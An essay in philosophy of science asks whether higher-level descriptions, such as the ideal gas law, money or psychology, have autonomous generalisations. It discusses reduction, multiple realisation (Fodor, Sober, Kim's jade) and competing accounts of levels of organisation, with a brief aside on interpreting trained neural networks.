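# Do higher-level descriptions of a system have generalisations of their own?

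## What it means for a level to have generalisations of its own

One and the same thing can have several true descriptions. A gas in a sealed box is a vast number of molecules, and a complete account of it at one moment would give the position and the momentum of every one of them, which takes six numbers per molecule. The philosopher of science James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, puts the total for a gas at more than 10²⁴. The same gas also has a pressure, a volume and a temperature, and these few quantities obey a rule, the ideal gas law:

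pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure, and we can predict this without knowing where any of the molecules are.

Economies, minds and computer programs can also be described either in larger terms or in terms of their small parts. In each case, we can ask whether generalisations in the larger terms stay true whatever the small parts are doing, and what it means if they do. One answer is that the gas law is a convenient shorthand for anyone who cannot keep track of 10²⁴ numbers. Another is that the gas has a real regularity that most facts about its molecules don't affect. People disagree partly because they use the same few words in different ways, so definitions come first.

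### The vocabulary

A higher-level description uses fewer or coarser terms than some other description of the same thing. A description of cells, for example, is higher-level than one of molecules but lower-level than one of animals. A level is a set of things or variables that people describe together. Philosophers dispute whether nature itself comes in levels. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, favours "a very deflationary reading", on which to talk of levels is only to say which details make no difference to which outcomes.

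A traffic jam illustrates the other terms. A reporter in a helicopter describes a jam two kilometres long, while a satellite company could give the position and speed of every car in it. The reporter's description supervenes on the company's, which means that the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level does. The jam cannot grow, shrink or move unless at least one car does something different. Two similar cars could swap places, though, without changing the jam. Each arrangement of cars that would make the reporter's statement true is a realiser of the two-kilometre jam. Getting from the cars to the jam requires a coarse-graining, a rule that groups many lower-level states into one higher-level state, such as counting the cars on each hundred metres of road and ignoring everything else about them.

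Traffic jams have a generalisation of their own, which is that a jam tends to move backwards along the road although every car in it is heading forwards. The drivers' behaviour explains this. Each driver brakes a moment after the car in front does, so the braking spreads towards the rear while the cars at the front pull away. Deriving or explaining a higher-level generalisation from lower-level ones in this way is called a reduction. A description of one driver does not contain the word "jam", however, so the derivation also needs a statement that links the two vocabularies, which philosophers call a bridge law. For instance, a bridge law might say that a jam is any stretch with more than ten cars per hundred metres of lane.

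Ernest Nagel gave this account of reduction its standard form. Anderson, in *The Reduction of Theories*, summarises it with the stock example of reducing the temperature of thermodynamics to the mean kinetic energy (the energy of motion) of the particles of statistical mechanics. The usual bridge law sets mean kinetic energy equal to (3/2)kT, where T is temperature and k is a constant. Kuipers, in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, sees two problems with this law. The first is that an equation works in both directions, so this one would equally allow a "reduction" of the molecular theory to the theory of heat, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* requires that a thing reduce to something more basic than itself. The second is that the law is open to the complaint that a bridge should state an identity, meaning that one thing is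 the other.

Many reductionists want more than the ability to derive higher-level facts from lower-level ones, and *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (Woodward 2023) shows why. If minds were wholly separate from brains but bridge laws connected the two, someone could still deduce facts about minds from facts about brains, even though dualism would be true. The dispute about autonomy is nevertheless mostly about derivation.

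### Strict laws and looser generalisations

A generalisation states how some variables depend on others over a range of conditions. The strictest kind is a law that holds everywhere and without exception. Such laws are scarce outside fundamental physics. Water boils at 100°C, but at a lower temperature on top of Everest. Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends when passing between materials, applies only to materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Economists hold that a rise in price lowers the quantity people demand, provided that competition is close to ideal and other markets make little difference. Philosophers call laws that depend on such conditions *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

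If only exceptionless laws counted, the question about higher levels would have a quick and uninteresting answer. Woodward (2001) discusses Sandra Mitchell's proposal that biologists give up the sharp division between laws and accidents and instead place generalisations on scales, one of which is stability. In Woodward's later usage, a causal relationship is stable to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. The boiling point of water is fairly stable by this measure, unlike a fashion in shoes.

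Exceptions to a rule differ from chance outcomes. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, imagines a gene that protects smokers from the cancers that smoking causes. People with the gene are exceptions to the rule that smoking causes cancer, so researchers can restrict the rule to people without it. Some of the remaining smokers will still escape cancer. If that is pure chance, the rule can still be strict, as a statement of probability. But restricting a rule can make it empty if the restriction only says that the rule holds except where it fails. Robertson accepts that scientists cannot always state the restriction, and thinks it is enough that they could in principle discover it. This is more reassuring for water, where pressure accounts for the variation, than for generalisations whose exceptions nobody has yet explained.

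### Four meanings of autonomy

In the broadest sense, a higher-level generalisation is autonomous to the degree that it holds without further information about the lower level. Writers have also used "autonomy" in at least four more specific senses.

Independence of method is the kind that nobody denies. Ecologists who follow wildebeest across the Serengeti do not study quantum mechanics, although its basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, presumably applies to wildebeest as to everything else. Robertson observes that the revolution in physics in 1905 left ecology, geology and chemistry unchanged. By itself this is a fact about how scientists divide their work, and it has two rival explanations. One is that the quantum calculation for a wildebeest is too hard, and ecology is a makeshift. The other is that the quantum details make no difference to what ecologists want to know. Robertson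 objects that the first explanation makes ecology's success a matter of luck, because if people ignore physics only when the calculations are too hard, it is surprising that ignoring it works so well. This is a good objection, though it does not explain what in the world makes it safe to ignore the physics.

Jerry Fodor, whose 1974 paper started the modern debate, tied autonomy to irreducibility. He held that a science such as psychology or economics is autonomous because its laws cannot be derived from physics using bridge laws. His main reason was that a kind such as money can be realised by things with nothing physical in common. Woodward (2023) points out an odd consequence of this view. If every psychological term matched a neurobiological term one to one, psychology would be reducible and so, for Fodor, not autonomous. Yet its generalisations would be exactly as accurate as those of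 neurobiology, and psychologists would never need to consult neurobiology.

A much stronger idea is full metaphysical independence, on which the higher-level facts and laws could differ while the physical facts stayed the same. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavers between this claim and a merely epistemological one, about what people can know and how they find it out. In Loewer's illustration, as Robertson retells it, God has fixed every physical fact but can still choose the rest, so there might be square oranges or entirely different economies. Supervenience rules this out, because it allows no higher-level difference without a physical one. Fodor accepted supervenience, so he could not consistently claim this independence.

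The remaining meaning is conditional irrelevance: once the higher-level variables have their values, further changes to lower-level detail make no difference to the outcome. Woodward defines it through interventions, that is, through what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Take an outcome E, some higher-level variables U and some lower-level variables L. The L are irrelevant to E conditional on U when three things are true:

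- some interventions on U change E;
- some interventions on L change E;
- with U held at a given value, no intervention on L that is compatible with that value changes E.

The second condition keeps the definition from being trivial. Nobody would call boiling autonomous of the kettle's colour, because colour had no influence on when the water boils to begin with. The motion of the water molecules, by contrast, has a great deal of influence.

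Robertson puts the same idea in terms of probability and works it through for the kettle. Let A be the fact that the water boils, B the fact that its temperature is 100°C, and b one exact state of motion of all the molecules at that temperature. Then

P(A | b) > P(A)

because molecules in that state of motion make boiling more likely. But also

P(A | B and b) = P(A | B)

because, given the temperature, it adds nothing to know which molecule is moving in which way. Exchange any two molecules and the kettle boils as before. Since b already settles that B is true, the second formula comes down to a demand on realisers: every state of motion that amounts to 100°C must give boiling the same probability.

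Coin-tossing is an awkward case for the formula. If the lower level is deterministic, the exact way a coin leaves the thumb settles how it lands. The probability of heads is then 1 or 0 given that exact state, but a half given only that someone tossed the coin, so the two sides of the formula are unequal. Robertson nevertheless cites coin-tossing as a classic example of a higher-level rule that holds alongside a lower-level one. It is an example only if the outcome is the share of heads over many tosses, because within broad limits the manner of tossing makes no difference to that share.

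Conditional irrelevance is also a stricter requirement than multiple realisation, in which one higher-level property has realisers of different lower-level kinds. Woodward imagines human brains and silicon Martian brains that both obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, but only while their wiring and chemistry are in one very special condition. The generalisations fail if that condition is disturbed at all. Belief and desire would each have two quite different realisers, but psychologists would still constantly need neurobiology.

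### Reducible and autonomous at once

The gas law shows that autonomy in this last sense is compatible with reduction. Physicists derive pV = nRT from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of molecules behave, and the derivation is about as good a reduction as science has. Yet given the amount of gas, the temperature and the volume, the particular motions of the molecules make no difference to the pressure. The derivation is consistent with that fact and helps to show which details make no difference. Robertson adds that the law follows from both classical and quantum statistical mechanics, so the pioneers of thermodynamics could get it right without knowing about the quantum nature of matter.

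The same gas shows that this autonomy comes in degrees. For some exceptional arrangements of molecules, the macroscopic variables do not determine what the gas will do, though Woodward notes that these form a set of measure zero, a vanishing share of all possible arrangements. Autonomy also depends on which outcome is being explained. The pressure of a dilute gas can be explained without quantum mechanics, but its specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of the gas by one degree, cannot. And a theory may need only a little information about the lower level. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow have the same form for oil and water, and an engineer who uses them needs to supply only a few numbers that depend on the molecules, such as the viscosity.

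Autonomy in this sense belongs to particular facts more than to whole sciences. An evolutionary biologist doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why the European robin migrates, but Robertson reports that explaining how it navigates does require a quantum description. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about neurons are relevant to many psychological outcomes even after the psychological variables are taken into account, and that an explanation of those outcomes that mixes the two levels will be better than a purely psychological one. He claims only that where conditional irrelevance holds, a higher-level explanation loses nothing by leaving out the details, not that it is better than a lower-level explanation someone has actually produced. People want explanations that omit the details because of human limits, but whether one exists in a given case depends on the system.

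### Trained networks, and the cases in dispute

Some of the newest cases concern trained neural networks. A neural network is a calculation that runs through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps a huge number of times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. No programmer writes the resulting procedure. A language model is a neural network trained largely to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers with a copy of a network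 can read and change every weight and activation, so they have a complete lower-level description, which they never have for a brain. But having it doesn't establish whether any shorter description, of the network as an algorithm or as a character, supports generalisations.

The disputed cases are used in different arguments. The textbook hierarchy from particles to societies is used to support the claim that nature comes in layers, each reducible to the one beneath. Fodor used money to argue that a law's realisers can be too varied for the law to be reduced. Jaegwon Kim replied that a kind so mixed may support no law at all, using the example of jade, a name for two different minerals. For the gas, physics offers an explanation of why most molecular detail can be ignored. The example of a pigeon that pecks at red things, including scarlet ones, raises the question of which level does the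 causing. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, allows a formal test of closure. A higher-level process is closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full lower-level past does.

Daniel Dennett used pain to distinguish explanations of a person from explanations of the person's parts. A chess program is a test of how well a player can be explained by dividing it into simpler parts with simpler jobs. Nerve circuits that drive stomach rhythms, and artificial networks that do clock arithmetic, can behave alike but differ inside, which limits what behaviour reveals about mechanism. Researchers can intervene on the activations of a language model that compares prices to test whether a proposed algorithm describes the network. They can likewise ask whether a description of a chatbot's character traits predicts what it will do in situations that nobody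 has tried.

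## The textbook hierarchy from particles to societies

Many biology textbooks organise their subject into levels. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, and the series continues through tissues, organs and organisms to populations, ecosystems and the biosphere. Whether each level has its own laws, which specialists can study without examining the levels below, depends on what puts a thing at one level rather than another. Philosophers have given several conflicting accounts of what determines a thing's level.

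### Six levels and a plan to reduce them

The best-known philosophical version dates from 1958. Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, listed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They chose these to satisfy six conditions:

- There are several levels.
- Their number is finite.
- Exactly one of them is the lowest.
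- Everything above the lowest level divides completely into things from the next level down.
- Nothing has a part that belongs to a higher level than its own.
- The levels are natural ones by the standards of current science, and each step down is a crucial step towards explaining everything in physical terms.

Oppenheim and Putnam meant the list to map a route to a single science that could explain everything. In their account, one theory reduces another when it explains every observation that the other explains and is at least as well systematised, so that any extra complexity is matched by extra explanatory power. This notion is wider than Nagel's because it does not require bridge laws. If a theory of cells explained everything that a theory of animals explains, biologists could use it in place of the animal theory even if they could not translate every term. Oppenheim and Putnam called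 a reduction a micro-reduction when the reducing theory also describes the parts of the things that the other theory describes, as with cells and animals.

Micro-reduction is transitive, so if psychology reduces to the theory of nerve cells, that theory to biochemistry, and biochemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it would be "fantastic" to explain even the simplest psychological regularity directly from subatomic theory, so they defended only the step from each level to the next. They also had to fix the vocabulary of each level in advance, because otherwise the steps would be too easy. Someone could define a property, Tran, which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then "explain" the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms have Tran.

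Oppenheim and Putnam presented the plan as a hypothesis and offered evidence for it. James Watson and Francis Crick had recently used the structure of DNA to explain how cells copy genetic information, a step from cells to molecules. For social groups, Oppenheim and Putnam cited economics, including Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. They held that economists already explained such laws through the preferences and choices of individuals. But they admitted that reduction had made little progress at the social level, partly because there was little established theory to reduce.

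That admission suggests that composition, the relation of parts to wholes, implies little about laws. Societies consist of people whether or not there are any laws of society. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt illustrates the point by imagining a hierarchy that goes up a level every time two similar things join into a pair, with one level for two cells, another for four, another for eight and so on. This would be a perfectly regular hierarchy of parts and wholes, but after the first few divisions of a fertilised egg, hardly any regularities in nature would match its levels.

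Composition doesn't even produce neat levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the example of blood, which counts as a tissue but contains water and vitamins that belong to no cell. An animal with blood therefore does not divide completely into cells, and on a strict reading of the conditions it is not on the level above cells. Oppenheim and Putnam noticed a similar problem with a man in a phone booth, since the man is a living thing and the booth is only a structure of molecules. They thought the case harmless because a theory of people and a theory of phone booths would together cover it. Blood is a more serious problem because these animals cannot live without it.

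A bacterium and a neuron (a nerve cell) are also hard to place. The list of six puts them at the same level because both are cells. But a bacterium is a complete organism, and by that standard it ranks above a neuron, which is only part of one. Potochnik's *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* describes a third ranking, based on the major transitions in evolution, that places bacteria level with organelles, the working parts inside a larger cell, and so below neurons. Each ranking rests on real facts about parts and wholes, so we cannot use those facts to choose among them.

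### Ranking by size

In *Levels*, Craver separates three questions about any way of sorting things into levels: what kinds of thing are sorted, what puts two of them at different levels, and what puts two of them at the same level. All three are easy to answer when things are sorted by size. In Craver's discussion of *Size levels*, the items are objects, larger objects are higher, and objects in the same size range share a level. A neuron is higher than a bacterium, because a bacterium is typically about a thousandth of a millimetre long and the body of a neuron is usually at least several times as wide. Size levels also extend across all of nature, whereas a hierarchy of parts has to branch, as Craver explains in *Parts and wholes*, because galaxies and human societies have different kinds of parts.

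Things of similar size share some generalisations, because size affects which physical forces matter most. A speck of dust and a bacterium are otherwise very different, but both jiggle in still water as molecules strike them from all sides. This is called Brownian motion, and Wimsatt notes that its discoverer at first assumed that all the particles moving this way were alive.

The generalisation does not follow from size alone, however. In 1974 and 1975, contributors to *Nature* discussed whether a microscopic black hole had caused the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia. They dropped the idea when someone pointed out that the black hole should have caused a similar explosion soon afterwards as it came out through the Baltic Sea. Wimsatt observes that a black hole the size of a bacterium would not jiggle in water, because it would be far too massive for molecules to move. Size levels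 have generalisations of their own only to the extent that size correlates with other properties, such as mass.

### Wimsatt's peaks

Wimsatt himself defines levels by how regular and predictable things are at different sizes. If regularity and predictability are plotted against size, he expects sharp peaks at the sizes of atoms and molecules and broader, less distinct ones at larger sizes. Levels are these peaks, or "local maxima of regularity and predictability". Things near a peak interact mostly with one another, so scientists can describe them with fairly simple theories. On this account a level must have stable generalisations, since there would be no peak without them, but whether there are any peaks, and at which sizes, is an empirical question.

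Wimsatt also argues that the generalisations at a peak are largely independent of lower-level detail. A large system has vastly more possible states at the lower level than at the higher one, so many lower-level states must correspond to each higher-level state. Since the lower-level states change constantly while the higher-level state persists, most of those changes must make no difference at the higher level. The reasoning is good, but the stability of the higher level is one of its premises, so it cannot show that any particular higher level is stable.

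Wimsatt uses heredity as evidence that such stability exists even where small details sometimes matter a great deal. Brothers and sisters typically differ at thousands of places in their genes, and a change at a single place can cause sickle-cell anaemia. If most genetic differences had such large effects, children would hardly resemble their parents. But elephants give birth to elephants, and offspring inherit many individual traits far more reliably than chance would allow, so most genetic differences cannot have large effects.

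The jiggling particle is an awkward case for this account. What an observer sees as one jerk usually comes from a brief imbalance among many molecular collisions, and how many collisions make up a jerk depends on the magnification and the observer's eyesight. Wimsatt concludes that the particle lies between levels. The clusters of collisions that drive it are too short-lived to count as things in their own right, so an explanation has to refer both to the molecules below and to the observer above. Yet the particle obeys an excellent generalisation. Averaged over many trials, the square of its distance from where it started grows in proportion to the time, as Albert Einstein worked out in 1905, and this holds for both dust and pollen.

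Wimsatt could reply that a peak requires many regularities, not just one. But he would then need a way to count them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists this as an open problem for the account, along with which kinds of regularity to include.

Wimsatt also accepts that levels can be hard to separate. Living things evolve to exploit any cue that helps them survive, at whatever scale it occurs, and the peaks blur as these connections multiply. The worst cases are what Wimsatt calls causal thickets, in which no division into levels fits well. Wimsatt thinks much of psychology and the social sciences is at least partly in this condition. So the account that ties levels most closely to generalisations gives the least support to the upper levels of the hierarchy.

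### Levels inside one mechanism

Craver defines levels only within a particular mechanism, not across all of nature. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces something, and for Craver one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the mechanism that produces the other. The standard example is an animal that remembers its way through a maze. The hippocampus, a region of its brain, forms a map of the maze. That process depends on lasting changes in the strength of the connections between neurons, and those changes depend on molecules such as the NMDA receptor, which responds to the signalling chemical glutamate. This mechanism has four levels, counting the remembering itself. The mechanism by which a protein folds has a quite different set of levels.

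On Craver's account, many pairs of things have no ranking, even inside one mechanism. NMDA receptors and the small sacs that release glutamate both take part in the changes between neurons, so neither is higher than the other. The receptor contains a site where glutamate binds, and the sac contains transport proteins. Neither of these is part of the other, and they are not direct parts of the same smaller mechanism, so the question of whether the binding site is above, below or level with the transport protein has no answer. The same goes for a bacterium and a neuron unless some mechanism includes both. A molecule drifting in seawater has no place in a cell's mechanisms, even if an identical molecule works inside that cell. Craver accepts these results and offers no positive account of what puts two things at the same level.

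Craver's levels of mechanisms imply very little about whether higher levels have generalisations of their own. Even if the maze mechanism works reliably, his definition leaves open how much its performance depends on fine details of the parts. Psychologists might need to know the chemistry of every receptor to predict whether the animal would find its way, and the mechanism would still have four levels. Craver says explicitly that believing in levels of mechanisms does not commit anyone to a tidy hierarchy of theories.

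### The case against levels

The philosophers of science Angela Potochnik and Markus Eronen think that other concepts are more useful than levels. Potochnik's main argument is that the various things people mean by "level" do not vary together. An ecosystem contains both large animals and tiny specks of waste, so the parts of one whole can differ enormously in size. Large processes are often slower than small ones, but not always. The solder in a single joint of an old lead pipe deforms very slowly, while the collapse it eventually causes in the whole water system is sudden.

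Potochnik also points out that a sodium ion, an electrically charged atom, can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water. If all the parts of a whole are one level below it, then the ion inside the elephant is at the same level as the elephant's liver, and its level may change when it leaves. Oppenheim and Putnam could answer that the ion belongs with the atoms wherever it is. But then the elephant has parts at many levels, and Oppenheim and Putnam would need a further rule to say which parts make up the next level down. Organs are an obvious choice for an elephant, but many multicellular organisms have none.

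Things at different supposed levels also affect one another. Woodward mentions bacteria that help to defeat armies, and the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which affects the ion channels (tiny gates) that are part of the membrane. Craver denies that things at different levels interact, but he means levels of mechanisms, where one item is part of what the other does. Umerez (2016) objects that Craver's view leaves no room for genuine relations between levels, which hierarchical approaches in biology treat as causally important.

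Eronen rejects even the local version, arguing in *No Levels, No Problems* (2013) that Craver and William Bechtel, who developed the account of mechanisms together, provide no plausible test for being at the same level. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen argues that biologists can get everything they want from levels by using composition and scale, which are more clearly defined. But cells come in many sizes, so it is hard to find a scale that could replace the cellular level. Eronen later joined Daniel Brooks in defending levels as a rule of thumb for organising research. Potochnik doubts that people can keep a rule of thumb within its limits, citing Herbert Simon, who based levels on evolutionary history but then included tissues and organs, which belong to a ranking based on embryonic development.

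These arguments are reasons to doubt that layers extend across nature, but not to doubt any particular higher-level generalisation. The ideal gas law would be just as stable even if there were no way to compare the levels of a gas with those of an elephant.

### Levels defined by their generalisations

Woodward uses the word "level" without the layered hierarchy. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, Woodward defines a level as "a set of linked phenomena, related by stable generalizations, that are relatively autonomous", and invites readers who dislike the word to use "scale" instead. Autonomy here means conditional irrelevance, so the definition does not mention parts and wholes.

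Nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, so a hierarchy based on parts puts them together below the molecule. But chemists need to know a great deal about how electrons respond to electrical forces, while they can ignore almost everything about the forces inside a nucleus once they know its mass and charge. On Woodward's definition, the electrical behaviour of electrons therefore belongs with chemistry, and the forces inside the nucleus belong to a different level.

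The definition makes it trivially true that levels have generalisations of their own, just as triangles have three sides. We still have to discover which sets of phenomena qualify as levels, for which outcomes and to what degree. The variables of chemistry qualify for most chemical outcomes. Genes do not fully qualify for cancer, although genetic faults are among its causes, because the stiffness of the surrounding tissue also affects how a tumour grows. A theory based only on genes would therefore need information from a larger scale.

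This narrower definition leaves out other scientific uses of "level". Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* notes that scientists also use the word for parts and wholes, and for the point at which a calculation becomes too hard to carry further, and calls it arbitrary to privilege any one of these uses. To describe the membrane's voltage as acting "downwards" on the ion channels, Woodward has to rely on a sense such as composition. The narrower definition is still the useful one for questions about autonomy, because under it economists cannot argue that a society is a level above its members and must therefore have laws of its own. They have to find the laws first, and check that they hold without further information about the members. Oppenheim and Putnam put social groups at the top of their hierarchy when they knew of hardly any established theory about them, so by Woodward's definition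 it was still an open question whether social groups were a level at all.

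## Money and jade: many realisers under one law

Suppose a government issues two silver coins with the same face value, but one contains less silver. Shopkeepers have to accept both, so people spend the lighter coins and keep the heavier ones, until hardly any heavy coins remain in circulation. This is an instance of Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) cited the law as a sign of progress towards reduction, but Fodor (1974) used it against them. His paper *Special Sciences*, whose subtitle proposes the disunity of science as a working hypothesis, argued that economics almost certainly does not reduce to physics. The special sciences are all the sciences except fundamental physics.

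### Fodor's argument from money

Fodor agreed with reductionists that every event economists study is also a physical event. Whenever someone pays for something, the payment has a true description in the language of physics, and physical laws apply to it. Fodor called this view token physicalism, a token being one particular event as opposed to a type of event. He denied that it implies reduction, because the types that economists recognise may not match any types that physicists recognise. The argument has five steps:

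1. To reduce a law of economics to physics, someone must derive it from physical laws, using bridge laws that match each economic term with a physical one.
2. A bridge law is itself a law, and the terms in a law must stand for natural kinds.
3. Some payments involve strings of shell beads, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covers them all has to be a long disjunction, that is, a list of alternatives joined by "or".
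4. This disjunction is not a natural kind of physics.
5. So money has no bridge law, and Gresham's law does not reduce.

Fodor used "natural kind" to mean, roughly, a kind that appears in the laws of some science. Things are often moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events, so they do not form a natural kind. Fodor admitted that this explains kinds in terms of laws, and that anyone who disagrees with him about kinds will probably disagree about laws too. He knew of no way to avoid this circularity.

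The third step is that a law has to cover possible payments as well as actual ones, and people could have used almost anything as money. Even if someone at the end of history listed every payment and described each one physically, the list would leave out payments that the law has to cover. Fodor thought that if money did match a single physical kind, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". This was his judgement about what scientists are likely to find, and he accepted that they could find otherwise.

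Fodor expected psychology to resist reduction for the same reason. Hilary Putnam had turned against the 1958 hypothesis by 1967, when he pointed out that anyone who identifies pain with a physical state has to find one state shared by mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain, and absent from every creature that cannot feel pain. Fodor added that if a computer could have psychological states at all, engineers could build equivalent computers out of practically anything, and no term from neurology would apply to them.

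The second step is stricter than reduction as Nagel described it. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, and Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, treat the requirement that bridge laws connect kinds with kinds as Fodor's addition. Both ask what would be wrong with a derivation that did not meet it.

### Laws above, laws beneath, and exceptions

Fodor proposed a looser relation between the sciences to replace reduction. The law of economics stands at the top, and beneath it stand separate physical laws, one for each realiser:

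| | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law of economics | P: good and bad money circulate at the same official value | Q: the good money goes out of circulation |
| Physical law for coins | A₁ | B₁ |
| Physical law for shells | A₂ | B₂ |
| Physical law for banknotes | A₃ | B₃ |

Each A is a physical description, covering the people and the shops, of one way for P to be true, and each B describes one way for Q to be true. Physicists could in principle explain every case of good money disappearing, using a different row each time. For Fodor, providing such explanations is the main purpose of reduction, and it can succeed even if the mechanisms have nothing in common.

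Fodor refused to combine the lower rows into a single law, "A₁ or A₂ or A₃ leads to B₁ or B₂ or B₃". The combined statement may be true, but he denied that joining laws with "or" produces a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but he did not think it was a further law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

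The looser scheme also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. If physical laws and bridge laws both hold without exception, so does any law derived from them. But people who want a drink and know where to find one usually go and get it, while someone whose leg has gone numb does not. In Fodor's scheme, that person's desire has a realiser on this occasion, A₄, that no physical law connects with any of the Bs, so the psychological law has an exception even though no physical law does. Psychologists could remove such exceptions by treating each realiser as a separate kind, just as economists could have one theory for coins and another for shells, but then they could no longer say anything about desire or money in general.

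This account makes it less clear why the top row is a law. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan asks why it is more than an accident that some realisers of P lead to Q if others do not. Millikan adds that Fodor later explained exceptions differently, holding that the lower-level laws are themselves incomplete and depend on further conditions.

### Sober's derivation

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober thought that Fodor's scheme contained a reduction already. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out this derivation, where n is the number of realisers:

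- If A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂, and so on up to Aₙ and Bₙ.
- So if A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ, then B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ.
- P is true exactly when A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ is true.
- Q is true exactly when B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₙ is true.
- So if P then Q.

The derivation is valid. Fodor objects that its second, third and fourth lines contain disjunctions and so are not laws, so the derivation does not explain why its conclusion is a law. Sober finds it hard to believe that Gresham's law becomes inexplicable because its derivation contains the word "or". If the laws of nature guarantee the premises, they also guarantee the conclusion.

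Sober also questions the claim that laws cannot be disjunctive. At a given pressure water boils at any temperature above 100°C, which means that it boils at 101°C, or 102°C, or 103°C, and so on. Fodor could answer that water boils by the same process at each temperature, whereas the realisers of money work in different ways. Sober accepts the difference but does not see why it should affect whether something is a law. Fodor's remaining argument is that people who allow disjunctive laws give up his account of natural kinds and have no replacement for it. Sober compares this to Pascal's wager, because it gives a motive for believing that laws are never disjunctive but no evidence that they never are.

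Someone might object that nobody could complete the third and fourth lines because the list of possible realisers is endless. Sober replies that this is a different argument, because a property can have many realisers without having endlessly many. If the problem is only that we do not know the whole list, our ignorance is not evidence about what is reducible in principle.

I think Sober is right that the derivation is genuine and that it explains something. But it assumes that every A leads to one of the Bs. It explains separately why the good money disappears in each case, but not why such different arrangements of matter all have that result.

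Fodor and Putnam also claimed that higher-level explanations are better because they are more general. Putnam's example was a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. The shapes and sizes of the peg and holes explain this, whatever rigid material the peg is made of. Putnam thought that an account of the peg's molecules would be a terrible explanation, if it explained anything at all. Sober answers that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. Science aims at both depth and breadth, and which one someone prefers on a given occasion is partly a matter of taste.

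Sober's example of useful detail is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then an average over the two:

P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A₁) × P(A₁ | smoking) + P(cancer | A₂) × P(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose, for illustration, that A₁ causes cancer in 20% of the people who inhale it and A₂ in 5%, and that 40% of smokers inhale A₁ and 60% inhale A₂. The overall rate is then 11%. If every manufacturer switched to A₂, the rate would fall to 5% without anyone smoking less. A lower-level detail would have changed the higher-level generalisation.

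Conditional irrelevance fails in this example, because even when we know that someone smokes, it still matters what is in the smoke. Sober expects the same of multiply realised properties in general, since there is usually no reason for different realisers to give an outcome exactly the same probability. If he is right, the variety that Fodor used to block reduction tends to undermine autonomy in the sense of conditional irrelevance. The gas law shows that it does not have to, but where different realisers do give the same probability, that needs an explanation.

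### Kim's jade

Kim accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that mental states have many different realisers, but he argued that Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this.

Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade, but they have different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of jade samples have all been green, and then someone checks the records and finds that every sample was jadeite. The records would support the claim that jadeite is green, but we would no longer think they supported the claim that jade is green, because they contain nothing about nephrite. Jade is therefore not projectible. Emeralds can also be divided into African ones and all the others, but we can still generalise from African emeralds to the rest, because all emeralds are alike in the relevant ways.

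Block gives a medical version, an imagined case in which ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, with no failures. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If that disjunction were projectible, the 50,000 cases would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps anyone with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus, even though nobody in the records had lupus.

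Kim applied the same test to pain. He imagined that pain has one realiser in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and considered the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed this for humans. Kim saw no reason to expect it to hold for Martians too, because it depends on how human brains are wired and Martians are wired differently.

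Something is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states on the list of realisers, so any evidence about pain is also evidence about the list. If the realisers are alike enough for us to learn about one from another, then the list is a proper kind, Fodor's objection to the bridge law fails, and pain reduces to that kind. If they are too different for that, then neither the list nor pain is projectible, and there are no laws about pain in general for an autonomous psychology to state. Kim thought that people who stressed how varied the realisers are were committed to this second conclusion.

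Some philosophers define pain by its role, as the property of being in a state that has pain's typical causes and effects. Kim replied that this does not help, because if only three states have those causes and effects, being in such a state is the same as being in one of the three.

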